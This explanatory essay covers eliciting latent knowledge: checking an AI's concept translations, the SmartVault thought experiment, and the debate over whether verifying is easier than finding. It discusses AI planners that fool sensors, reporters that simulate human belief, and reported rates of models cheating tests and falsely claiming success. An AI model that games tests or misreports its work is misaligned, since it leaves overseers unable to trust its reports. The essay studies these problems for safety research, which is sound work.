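# Whether humans can check translations of an AI's concepts that they could not have produced

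## What a concept translation is and what it means to check one

People describe the world using concepts, such as rooms, diamonds and temperatures, and beliefs about how those concepts relate. AI researchers call a set of concepts and the relations among them an *ontology*. A machine-learning model that predicts the world well also has an internal description of it, but the model learns that description in training, and it may not use the same concepts people do. A *concept translation* is a function that takes an AI model's internal state and returns the values of human concepts, such as whether a diamond is in a room.

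The problem predates today's large models. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes an agent whose goals are defined in one ontology, O₀, and who then adopts a better one, O₁. It proposes a function φ that maps O₁ back to O₀. If U scores states of O₀, then U∘φ (apply φ, then U) scores states of O₁, and the agent keeps its goals.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) call that paper the first write-up of the problem they know of. They wrote their own report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for ways of training AI systems that stay safe even in the worst case. ARC's short post announcing the report, *ARC's first technical report*, described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. If a second AI system proposes such a map, somebody has to decide whether it is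 right, and this *checker* may have been unable to find the map alone.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues set the problem in an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond with a camera and many sensors and actuators. People can watch the room on camera, but they cannot control the actuators well enough to stop a skilled robber, so they train an AI system to control them. The system's main part is a *predictor*, which takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. A search procedure tries many sequences and picks one whose predicted footage people would like.

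The flaw is that people rate footage, and some action sequences end with a fake on the pedestal or a camera that still shows a diamond after the real one is gone. Extra cameras help, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, because a good enough planner might fool all of them at once. A guard who walks in to look amounts to one more sensor, and in their worst case the system incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report itself.

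Still, the predictor must have taken the tampering into account somewhere, or it could not have predicted what a compromised camera would show. In a neural network, that information is in the *activations*, the lists of numbers the network computes between its input and its output. To extract it, the researchers add a *reporter*, a second output branch that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions in plain language. Anyone who asks "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and gets the answer "no" can reject the plan without knowing how the theft worked.

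### Translation as a set of functions

Activations are hard to analyze theoretically, so Christiano and colleagues assume a simpler predictor that reasons with a *Bayes net*. A Bayes net is a diagram of uncertain quantities, called nodes, with an arrow from one node to another where the second depends on the first. Each node has a rule that gives the probability of each of its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. For example, rain and a sprinkler can both wet the pavement, so each has an arrow to the "wet pavement" node. Someone who sees wet pavement can then use the net to work out how likely it is that it rained.

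The predictor's Bayes net has nodes for the earlier footage, the actions and the later footage. Its hidden nodes can represent anything, from the presence of the diamond to the voltage on one wire. The predictor fixes the earlier footage and the actions, works out the joint probabilities of everything else, and outputs the predicted later footage. If it expects a diamond on screen because a robber will tamper with the camera, those joint probabilities must account for the tampering. The people have their own Bayes net, with its own nodes.

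No real network or person reasons quite like this. The paper argues that if a training method fails on such a clean case, it should not be trusted on a messy one. That seems fair as a way to find failures, but it would not justify declaring a method successful because it passed.

The translation they want is a set of functions, one for each human node, each of which reads some of the predictor's nodes. In their example, the human node is the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor has one node for every position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever occupies that position. The function loops over the positions, finds the diamond, and returns the human value that covers its coordinates.

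Even this function can be wrong. A country's borders are fixed, but a pack moves, so the function has to locate the robber before it can determine which coordinates lie inside the pack. It also loses information, because a huge number of positions map to "out of the country" and nobody can recover the diamond's exact position from that output.

A reporter that answers by applying such functions is a *direct translator*, while a *human simulator* works out what a person would believe on seeing the footage. Christiano and colleagues explain only informally what makes a function the right one. In their picture, each net predicts well because it corresponds somehow to reality, and the right function combines the two correspondences, going from the predictor's net to reality and then from reality to the human's net. They concede that they cannot specify this precisely or say why such functions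 should exist in general.

### A worked case: the Game of Life

Christiano and colleagues can at least give an example where the right functions are clear. They imagine a toy universe whose only physical laws are the rules of Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with three live neighbours comes alive, and all other cells die or stay dead.

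The predictor has learned the rules. Its internal state is a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid, and it handles each new observation by discarding the histories that conflict with it and rescaling the rest. The inhabitants never see a cell. They see only the number of live cells in each 1000-by-1000 block, and out of those counts they have built a rough science of objects:

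| Human object | Live cells | Behaviour | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | varies | grows and shrinks at random | two objects collide |
| Stable | varies | still | Active, on 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | still | Active, on 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | moves back and forth | Active, on 3% of steps |
| C | 6 to 8 | flickers | Active, on 1% of steps |
| D | 5 | moves diagonally | Active, on 2% of steps |
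| E | 13 | moves orthogonally | Active, on 0.1% of steps |

The translation is a dictionary from these letters to arrangements of cells. To find the probability that a D occupies some place at step 30, the translator checks the grid at step 30 of each history for D's arrangement at that place, then adds up the probabilities of the histories where it appears there. If three histories remain, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the arrangement appears there in the first and the last, the answer is 0.7.

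D behaves like the pattern that players of the game call a glider. A glider passes through four shapes as it moves and can travel in any of four directions, so a full entry for D lists sixteen arrangements of five cells. Whoever writes the entry for A has to decide which patterns it covers. Two still patterns have four live cells, a solid square and a hollow diamond, and people who see only counts would have one word for both. The inhabitants would accept either a function that returns "A" only for the square or one that returns it for both patterns. Larger objects need longer entries because the dictionary has to list every cell.

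### How far apart the two sets of concepts may be

In the Game of Life, the model's concepts are lower-level than the human ones, and the translation builds large things out of small ones. Similarly, in physics, people might use rigid bodies where a model uses atoms, or the standard model of particle physics where a model uses strings. Christiano and colleagues find this kind of mismatch useful for examples but don't much expect it to occur, and they think the right translation would be comparatively easy to pick out if it did.

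A model's concepts could also be higher-level than human ones. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of long-range forecasts based on alien principles about memes and sociology that don't mention any individual's beliefs or preferences. These principles would still have consequences for individuals, but the model would have no node for a particular person's wishes that a reporter could read.

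They worry most by far about a *messy* mismatch, in which the model's workings do not line up with human concepts at any level, and perhaps do not consist of anything a person would call an abstraction. The model might instead use heuristics that no one can separate from particular beliefs, or a web of correlations with no hierarchy. Their evidence in 2021 was that researchers could recognise some of the structure inside large language models but not much of the rest. That may be due to the researchers' tools as much as to the models. They also grant that the models may think mostly in familiar concepts.

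Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, are more hopeful. They conclude that concepts converge by default, at least to a large extent. Part of their evidence is that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so babies must have picked out the candidate meanings before they heard it. They also note that neural networks contain much structure that people can interpret, and that engineers have had success merging different networks, which suggests shared internal representations.

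They also prove when a translation must exist. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, such as two separated chunks of a gas, and each agent has a hidden variable that accounts for everything the chunks have in common. The first agent's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the second's, whatever variable the second uses, if and only if each chunk alone is enough to determine the first agent's variable. Temperature approximately meets this condition, because measuring any one chunk reveals it.

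The idea of the proof is that the second agent's variable must capture everything the two chunks share, including temperature. Conversely, a concept with the guarantee must be readable from each chunk alone, because the second agent could use the full state of either chunk as its variable.

This result shows that, under its condition, there is a function from the model's state to a human concept, which is the direction a checker cares about. It does not identify that function. Wentworth and Lorell note that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which variables. It is also not obvious that the vault's hard cases meet the condition, because a thief who covers his tracks tries to keep the evidence from turning up in many places.

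When no exact counterpart exists, it is unclear what a correct answer would be. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define an honest answer as one that reports the value most probable under the agent's own model. This is the most careful definition so far, but it assumes that the agent and its developers share one set of variables. It leaves open what honesty would mean for a question about a variable that maps to nothing in the agent's model.

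Christiano and colleagues use examples to partly explain what makes a translation correct. Suppose a model represents only shifting physical fields and has no object for "this chair". If someone asks whether this is the same chair as a minute ago, the model should say yes when the chair looks the same for the ordinary reason that nothing happened to it. If somebody swapped in a lookalike, that answer is wrong, however the swap was done. Or suppose people attribute flu to miasma, or bad air, while the model represents viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party because of a virus, "miasma was present" is an acceptable translation. If someone poisoned them, it isn't. In these cases, the translation has to keep the human's explanation of what they see tied to its usual kind of cause. This works for clear-cut questions about diamonds and chairs. Christiano and colleagues deliberately set borderline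 cases aside.

### Three jobs that go by the name of checking

"Checking a translation" can mean judging a single answer. If the reporter says that the diamond is gone, the checker needs access to one fact, whether it is gone, and no understanding of the function. Friedl and colleagues call a variable *latent* for someone who cannot observe it directly, and their examples show two ways in which access can fail. Neptune was latent for astronomers because they lacked an observation of it until Johann Galle pointed a telescope at it in 1846. A drone operator may receive every laser range reading the drone does but be unable to interpret them. A correct answer also shows little about how the reporter arrived at it. In the Game of Life, for example, a reporter that always denies seeing a D will be right about most places on the grid.

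A larger task is to judge the whole mapping over a stated range of cases, such as every scenario in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can follow everything that happens. The checker can sample answers across the range or, if the function is short enough, read it for errors, as one could read the glider entry for a missing shape. The 2011 paper proposed a test at this level, *bisimulation*, which requires that predicting in the new ontology and then translating give the same result as translating and then predicting in the old one. Christiano and colleagues reply with a counterexample in which a vault is in state X, but someone has rigged its sensors to look like state Y. The mapping that scores best on the test translates X as Y, because that reproduces what people expect to see next, even though they want to know that the vault is in X.

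The most important task for safety is judging the mapping on cases that nobody can label. Friedl and colleagues describe a model that learns to predict whether code is correct from an engineer's verdicts, all of them accurate, and then meets code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find. Predicting whether code is correct and predicting the engineer's verdict gave the same answers on the training examples, but they give different answers on the new code. Testing the model on more code like the training examples will not reveal which one it learned. The checker needs some reason other than a list of right answers to think that the mapping carries over.

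Christiano and colleagues imagine a human doing all of these jobs with AI assistants that help examine the predictor's net, partly because there may be too much material for a human to get through in a reasonable time. The assistants might come from schemes such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. For the sake of argument, they assume that the assistants report honestly and do their best, which is a generous assumption. Whether a case counts as impossible to label then depends on the whole team, so good assistants would reduce the number of such cases but might not eliminate them. In one of the report's scenarios, the attack on the vault corrupts the camera's memory through transistor behavior that human physics cannot yet explain, and the assistants cannot teach people the missing physics without far more computation than it took to train the predictor.

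## Why checking might be easier than finding, and when it is not

People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced. Someone who could never design a phone can still tell whether it makes calls. If concept translations can be checked in the same way, the checker does not need to be as capable as the system that proposed them. Computer scientists have an exact version of this idea for one class of problems, and AI safety researchers disagree about how far it extends beyond it.

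### Answers that come with a certificate

To solve a Sudoku puzzle, a person has to fill a 9-by-9 grid so that every row, column and 3-by-3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9. If the puzzle prints 30 digits, there are 9⁵¹ ways to fill the 51 blank cells, a 49-digit number. Good solvers rule out nearly all of these without trying them, but they still have to search. Someone who receives a completed grid only has to compare it with the printed digits and check that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit.

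Complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems need, describes the gap between finding and checking with two classes of yes-or-no questions. A type of question is in P if an algorithm can answer it in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. It is in NP if every "yes" has a *certificate*, a short piece of information that lets an algorithm confirm the "yes" within the same kind of time limit. For the question "Does this Sudoku puzzle have a solution?", a completed grid is a certificate. Everything in P is also in NP, because an algorithm that can answer the question without a certificate can ignore it. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains questions outside P, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, the Sudoku question, extended to grids of any size, is one of those outside P.

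Certificates in this sense can confirm only a "yes" answer. When a puzzle has no solution, there is no completed grid to check, and nobody knows of another kind of short certificate that would work for every unsolvable puzzle.

Outside complexity theory, the gap between checking and finding varies a lot. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Wei also notes that people can make checking easier by doing work in advance. An answer key makes a competition maths problem trivial to mark, and good test cases let a programmer check code without reading it line by line.

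### Wentworth's halting programs

In 2022 John Wentworth, who co-wrote *Natural Latents*, argued that people think checking is easier than finding because they look only at NP, the class of problems whose solutions are by definition easy to check. His counterexample was the question of whether a computer program halts, meaning that it eventually finishes instead of running forever. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since one line that prints a word will do, but telling whether somebody else's program halts can be extremely hard. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm answers that question correctly for every program.

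One objection is that the example compares two different tasks, since the writer chooses the program and the checker does not. If both had to answer the same question about the same program, the checker could never be worse off, because they could ignore the writer and do the work themselves. The writer of the one-line program could also explain why it halts, and that explanation would serve as a certificate. Similarly, anyone with two large primes can multiply them, but someone given only the product will struggle to see that it has exactly two prime factors until they are shown the primes. The objection is fair, but a certificate helps only if the proposer has one to give and the checker can read it.

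Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, replied that people who delegate work can insist on clear cases. Suppose someone orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile that measures 6.0000001 inches would require precise instruments and a ruling on what "tall" means, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who orders a program that halts can reject one that halts only if the standard axioms of arithmetic contain a contradiction, and ask for one that obviously halts.

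Wentworth answered that this works badly against an adversary. Someone trying to deceive the customer will look for a program that appears to halt and doesn't, so asking again may only produce a program whose failure to halt is harder to spot. The checker has to handle anything an opponent might choose, because the opponent needs only one thing to get through. He thought that people find reviewing papers easier than writing them only because nobody expects a reviewer to catch every error, and that if a missed error carried the death penalty, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that under such a rule nobody would feel competent to write papers either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching a cheat.

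He answered the adversary mainly by applying the same asymmetry again. Confirming that a program has no security hole is hard, but confirming a hole that somebody has already found is easy, and AI systems can do the finding. He had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves. In his experience, lay people could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

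Wentworth was not reassured, because he thought people would mostly fail to notice the tricks that had fooled them. He took juries' poor record as a sign that ordinary people often can't follow when one lawyer exposes a flaw in another's case. But juries could go wrong for other reasons, and Christiano had a better test in software, where someone who claims to have found a hole can attack the system and show everyone the result.

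A second weakness is harder to answer. Even if each bug an assistant reports is easy to confirm, the reports never establish that no bugs remain.

### Papers, quantum computers and chairs

Christiano also argued from ordinary research and engineering. He thinks it is easier to recognise a good computer science paper than to write one, although in machine learning the reader may need independent replications or access to the code. A customer can try out software and ask for explanations and tests. Physicists can far more easily confirm that quantum mechanics explains known phenomena than invent the theory. Running experiments on a finished quantum computer is also much easier than building one.

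Wentworth argues that programmers rarely prove their code correct because writing down exactly what the code should do usually takes about as much work as writing the code. He also thinks that most of the difficulty in hiring an expert is knowing what to ask. An employer can see that a program runs, but may not think to ask whether the next programmer will be able to understand and change it.

Wentworth gives the example of an office chair. A shopper can sit in it and find it comfortable, then get a sore neck from weeks of looking at a screen from a slightly wrong angle. Even then, the cause is hard to identify because people adjust their posture without noticing. Customers therefore get chairs they can sit on, because they can test that. Wentworth expects that people will likewise get AI with the properties they can easily check, which won't include everything that matters to them.

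Both sets of examples seem right, but they involve different kinds of properties. In Christiano's cases, a test can reveal the property the checker cares about. In Wentworth's, the buyer does not know which test to run, or the result arrives late. Even experts who are looking for the right thing can miss it for years. Mathematicians generally accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw, and Kempe was not trying to fool anyone.

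A check that looks easy can depend on a lot of preparation. Experts can judge a new cipher, for example, because cryptographers have spent decades learning how attackers break ciphers. One participant in these debates guessed that designing the Advanced Encryption Standard took perhaps a tenth of the effort that went into learning how to judge such designs. Cryptographers still cannot prove that the standard is secure.

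### A mapping has to be right for every input

A translation has to hold in every scenario that matters. Let s(x) be the predictor's internal state in scenario x, and let f be the proposed mapping from those states to a human concept. Let t(x) be the value of that concept implied by what the predictor represents, which is the true value whenever the predictor is right about the scenario. The mapping is right if f(s(x)) = t(x) for every x in the range that people care about. One scenario in which the two sides differ refutes it, but agreement in a thousand scenarios does not prove it, though testing a random sample can support an upper limit on how often it fails on scenarios of the same kind. The claim that a mapping is right is therefore more like "this Sudoku has no solution" or "this software has no security hole" than "this Sudoku has a solution".

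People can sometimes check a claim about every input, because a proof can cover all the inputs at once. In the Game of Life example, the entry for the object D lists sixteen arrangements of cells. A reader who knows the rules can step each arrangement forward by hand and confirm that it turns into another on the list, shifted across the grid. This is possible because the entry is short, the laws are known and the reader has a clear idea of what counts as a D. If a model's concepts don't match human ones at any level, the checker may have none of these advantages.

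Christiano's second use of the asymmetry also runs into trouble here, because it relies on people recognising a counterexample when someone points it out. They can do this for a software vulnerability by running the attack and seeing whether it works. But suppose a reporter answers that the diamond is on the pedestal when the predictor represents that a thief has replaced it with a perfect fake. To recognise this as a counterexample, people would have to know that the diamond is gone, and nothing they can observe shows that. If an assistant tells them the reporter is wrong, they have another claim to check. Two contradictory answers would show that at least one is wrong, but not which.

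Checking takes little effort in the easy scenarios, where a weak AI runs the vault, because Wei's answer key covers them. But the key leaves out the scenarios for which people want a translator.

### Whether the right mapping would "click into place"

Perhaps the right mapping would be obvious once people saw it, so they would not need a certificate. Christiano and colleagues considered this hope in 2021, after working through a proposal called *imitative generalization*. Human science may be too slow to catch up with a predictor trained by trial and error on huge amounts of data, so the proposal has a computer search for the change to the human Bayes net that would let people predict best. People would then adopt the changed net and use it to label difficult scenarios.

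The best net for prediction may have no node for "diamond" or "robber". Or it may keep the nodes but change what they stand for, which would be worse if people did not notice. People would then have an excellent model of the world but no way to use it to find out about the diamond.

People may be able to understand a neural net that they could never have discovered. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens are simulating our universe and hand us the code, along with enough computing power to run it and a renderer that turns it into video of us walking around and talking. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the rules unaided, but with the simulation running, people might match its parts to everyday reality in a few years. Once they found the true match, it might be so plainly right that their understanding would "click into place", and they could use what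 they had recognised to train a reporter.

The story makes it plausible that checking could be much easier than finding. But the checkers in the story know everyday life firsthand, so they can test each guess against a great many facts they are sure of. People guarding the vault can do that for ordinary days, but not for a theft that leaves no trace, so a mapping could fit the ordinary days perfectly and still fail on the theft.

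Christiano and colleagues objected, more basically, that hoping people would recognise a correct correspondence does not explain how they would do so. They wanted to describe a procedure by which people could tell, for any Bayes net, whether a correspondence is correct. They did not expect to have time to carry it out, but they wanted to be convinced that a team of people with AI assistants could, given long enough. Without such a procedure, they considered themselves back at the beginning, with a net that predicts well and a search for reporters that might turn up a human simulator.

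Their discussion of interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do, adds a reason to distrust the feeling that an explanation has clicked. If a human concept is a very complicated function of the network's activations, a reporter has room to "make up" the structure that the evaluators are looking for. In the worst case, the function is more complex than the predictor itself, so the concept could come from the function rather than the predictor. Evaluators might find the invented concept just as satisfying as a real one.

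They expect that choosing between interpretations would require consistency checks and judgements about which interpretation's concepts are less likely to have been invented from scratch. A complete definition of those checks, they say, would be a plausible solution to the whole problem. On this view, an easy check would help greatly, but designing one may be as hard as the original task.

### Honest search and selection for approval

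How reliable an approval is also depends on how the mapping was produced. Suppose checkers approve every right mapping and one in a hundred wrong ones. If a proposer searches honestly and finds the right mapping half the time, about 99% of the approved mappings will be right. If the proposer is instead a search process that never finds the right mapping, but tries a thousand wrong ones and submits whichever pass, about ten will pass and all of them will be wrong. The checkers are as accurate as before, but their approval no longer carries any information about whether a mapping is right.

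Training an AI system on human approval creates this kind of selection even if no one intends to deceive. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. If so, training will be best at producing whatever the check measures, which for a translation may be how convincing the mapping looks.

Wentworth makes the same point by counting. He argues that only a small fraction of the possible ten-page proposals that look good are good, because being good adds a complicated constraint. Christiano objected that the same argument would also count against proposals by human researchers, and that it leaves out the judge's skill. He agrees that fooling people is easier than doing good work when they judge quickly, but he thinks good work soon becomes easier when judges take their time and have critics to point out holes.

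The best answer to his first objection is that an AI system may produce its proposals differently from a human researcher. A human researcher can see some of the reasoning behind their own proposal, and honest mistakes are not chosen for their power to persuade. An AI system's reasoning may be very different from the human-readable argument it presents.

### The same dispute over AI-written alignment research

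*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an early plan for using AI in safety work, proposed having AI produce most alignment research while people focus on evaluating it, on the grounds that evaluation is "a lot easier".

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that how easily people can check research depends on its type. He is most hopeful where researchers only need to see whether a number went up, and fairly hopeful about normal science, where experiments and mathematical proof settle most questions. He expects much more trouble with conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, where people have little to rely on except thinking about it. AI assistants may improve human judgement, but he doubts they could enable average online crowd workers to evaluate new work in string theory.

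Concept translation seems to fall into more than one of Carlsmith's categories. Researchers can experiment on a network, but what makes a translation correct is a conceptual question, and it is hardest in cases that nobody can label. Carlsmith also suggests evaluating both the work and the process that produced it. Researchers would study how an AI system's behaviour carries over from tasks they can judge to tasks they cannot. He thinks this could be powerful if the system is not deliberately distorting the evidence.

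Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are more pessimistic in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), even though they assume that the AI systems doing the research are not trying to sabotage it. They worry about tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model under test what the test is for.

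They also expect that solutions for very capable AI may rest on concepts alien to people, in which case reviewers could not find the errors at all. The reviewers would then be in the same position as someone checking a translation of an AI's concepts.

Science usually survives bad judgement because later experiments expose it. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Physicists abandoned the idea after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Safety researchers may not get a second attempt, because they might discover a mistake only after deploying a dangerous system.

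The evidence on current systems is more limited than these arguments. Bowkis and colleagues cite company figures for coding tasks that have no solution. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. This behavior is easy to catch because the testers know that no solution exists. The figures show that systems sometimes falsely claim success, but they don't measure how often people would miss such claims on harder questions.

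*Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026), a report on AI agents that do algorithm research, describes verification as increasingly the core challenge as the systems get better at generating work. When an agent produced a faulty proof-like argument, the researchers often could not tell whether it was an honest mistake or an attempt to look correct. Proof is the standard in this field, so checking is unlikely to be easier in a subject without proofs. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) is more encouraging, but it covers ten failures that benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and it warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

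Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments on tasks that an expert can judge easily and a non-expert cannot. Non-experts would check answers with AI help, and comparing their judgments with the expert's would show how often they were right. The same design could test people who judge translations, but it would not reproduce the case in which a predictor uses concepts that nobody has, because the expert's concepts are human.

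## A translator that predicts human answers

Researchers worry most about a wrong translation whose answers look right to the people checking it. One example is the human simulator, which answers with what a person would believe. Christiano and colleagues spend most of their 2021 report looking for a training method that reliably produces a direct translator instead, but for each method they can imagine a case where it fails. These failures matter to a checker because each method relies on some sign that might distinguish the two translators, and each counterexample shows how that sign could be wrong.

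### One theft, two reporters

Suppose a robber puts a screen in front of the SmartVault's camera, then steals the diamond. The screen plays a film of the room with the diamond in it, and it goes up between two frames, so the footage shows nothing odd. The predictor has inferred all of this and predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond. Someone now asks the reporter whether the diamond is on the pedestal.

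A direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's state, at coordinates inside the robber's pack, and answers no.

A human simulator takes only the earlier footage, the actions and the predicted later footage from the predictor, not its representation of the diamond. It runs a copy of the human's Bayes net on this evidence. A person with the same evidence would see a diamond and no sign of a screen, and could not understand the actions, so the net places the diamond on the pedestal and the reporter answers yes.

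| What happens | Label a person gives | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | yes | yes | yes |
| Theft behind a screen that takes a second to go up | no | no | no |
| The same theft, but the labeller overlooks the screen | yes | no | yes |
| Theft behind a screen that goes up between frames | none that anyone can trust | no | yes |

The obvious way to train a reporter is to use only questions that people can answer with confidence, from scenarios in which a weak AI runs the vault. Training adjusts the reporter to lower its *loss*, a number that measures how far its answers are from the human answers used as labels. Both reporters answer all of these questions correctly, so they have the same loss and training on these labels does not favour either one.

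Labelling mistakes that follow from how people see and reason make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces them. Suppose people label 10,000 scenarios and overlook a slow screen in 20 of them. The direct translator disagrees with those 20 labels and the human simulator with none, so training favours the simulator. Random slips, such as pressing the wrong key, count about equally against both reporters. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume perfect labels, so the failures they describe don't depend on human error.

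They look for those failures by playing a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a possible world in which the method produces a reporter that gives a clearly wrong answer to a straightforward question, even though the predictor represents the truth. One such world is enough to reject the method, however unlikely it is.

### Better-informed labellers

If the problem is that labels record only what an observer can see, perhaps someone who knows more should write them. Christiano and colleagues first propose that a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened.

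Suppose the camera's software has 100 vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around 9. An observer wonders about 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any of them was used, and concludes that nobody touched the camera. A reporter that simulates the observer makes the same mistake, while a direct translator correctly answers that the camera was tampered with.

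But training could also find a simulator that is more thorough than any observer. It checks for all 100 vulnerabilities, finds number 9 and matches the operator's label. It can do this because the operator's trick is a human idea, which the observer could have followed if the operator had explained it. If even this simulator misses the trick, the breaker can suppose that the predictor misses it too, and then the direct translator also gets the question wrong. So no training example favours the direct translator. The two reporters give different answers only when an AI system runs the vault and uses something humans don't know, like the transistor attack.

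Christiano and colleagues next suppose that honest AI assistants speed up human science. The operator could then carry out and label attacks that people could not have understood before.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives a counterexample based on how much computation it takes to acquire knowledge. Training found the predictor's knowledge by adjusting numbers until its predictions improved, while human science proposes ideas that people understand, and the two processes may need different amounts of effort to reach the same knowledge. The paper compares AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a hypothetical system that can explain why a protein folds as it does, which might take far more computation to train. It also aims for a method that uses only slightly more computation than building the system without any safety work, because somebody might build the unsafe version if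 it were much more powerful. The breaker therefore imagines a reporter that simulates the best-informed team possible within that limit. The reporter answers every training question correctly as far as that team can tell, but it misses the attack that only the predictor understands.

Imitative generalization uses a computer to search for a better human Bayes net, which would avoid the work of doing the science. The breaker replies with a net that has no node for the diamond. People could use this net to label future footage but not thefts.

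Each of these strategies lets people label more scenarios, but the translator could still be a simulator of the better-informed people who labelled them. The strategies do help in practice. A simulator of a team with good assistants will miss fewer thefts than a simulator of one tired guard, and Christiano and colleagues do not rule out a team good enough that its simulator is always right. A checker who has studied the predictor for a year can also reject translations that would have fooled them on the first day. But agreement between the checker and the translator still means only that the answers match what this checker would conclude.

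### Penalties on how a reporter works

The answers may not distinguish the two reporters, so Christiano and colleagues add a penalty to the loss. Training then minimises L + R, where L measures wrong answers and R measures some feature of how the reporter computes its answers. When both reporters have the same L, training favours the one with the lower R. The builder's task is to find an R that is always lower for the direct translator.

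A human simulator has to contain a model of human beliefs and a way of reasoning with it, while a direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. Penalising complexity could therefore favour the translator. However, the simulator's size depends only on the human net, so it stays fixed as the predictor grows, but the translator's definitions can keep getting longer. The definition of the number of people in a room is fairly short for a predictor that represents rigid bodies, longer for one that represents molecules, and longer again for atoms or fields. Past some point the simulator is the simpler reporter. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that physics does not have endless layers like this, but they think other mismatches could have the same effect.

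A penalty on computation time looks more promising, because the simulator has to reason through the human net for each question, while the translator can look the answer up. But the predictor has 10¹³ nodes, and a lookup could require visiting a great many of them. The translator's lasting advantage is that it can reuse reasoning the predictor has already done. For that to matter, the training questions must include inferences that are hard for the simulator and that the predictor has solved. An encrypted message would not help, because neither reporter could decrypt it. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever set of questions would make this work.

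They also consider *when* the information a reporter uses becomes available. The predictor computes the footage last, so a reporter that depends on the footage is suspicious. Suppose the robber's screen rips an hour after the theft. A direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but a simulator also needs the predicted rip, because the rip affects what people will believe. Training could therefore penalise a reporter for the amount of computation behind the activations it reads.

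The breaker replies with the case of a very careful robber, who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond forever and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the robber may or may not take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either "the diamond will be there" or "people will believe it is there" therefore finishes early and answers yes.

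Finally, they propose penalising reporters that work with too many predictors. A direct translator works only with the predictor it was made for. It might test whether node 38 equals node 187, which means nothing in another predictor. Rearranging all the predictor's nodes except those for the footage would turn the translator's answers into gibberish but leave a simulator's unchanged. A bad reporter can avoid the penalty by memorising its own predictor and giving nonsense answers for any other. Memorising is easy if the predictor is huge but simple to describe, like a grid that follows the rules of the Game of Life.

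Each counterexample depends on a particular kind of predictor, and nobody has shown that real networks are like that. Christiano and colleagues think the penalties make the bad reporter's job harder and that some combination might still work. A checker could also use the quantities being penalized as evidence, since they can be estimated without knowing the right answers. A proposed translation that uses little besides the predicted footage deserves suspicion, though using earlier activations is only weak evidence in a translation's favor, because of the careful robber. Christiano and colleagues also discuss penalizing answers that don't fit together across scenarios, but they suspect that a bad reporter could learn to look consistent too.

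### The 2022 prize proposals

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to propose better methods. *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") reports 197 proposals. ARC gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Most proposals explored approaches that ARC had already considered.

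Several people proposed training methods that reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's state changes. If two scenarios have identical footage but the diamond is safe in one and gone in the other, the simulator has to give the same answer for both, while the translator can give different ones.

A simulator can defeat this by adding noise. Suppose a person watching the footage would put the chance of hidden tampering at 5%. The simulator uses the predictor's activations as a random seed to generate an arbitrary number between 0 and 1, and answers "stolen" whenever the number is below 0.05. Its answers now vary with the predictor's state, and each one describes a world that the person would consider possible, but they don't depend on whether the diamond is there.

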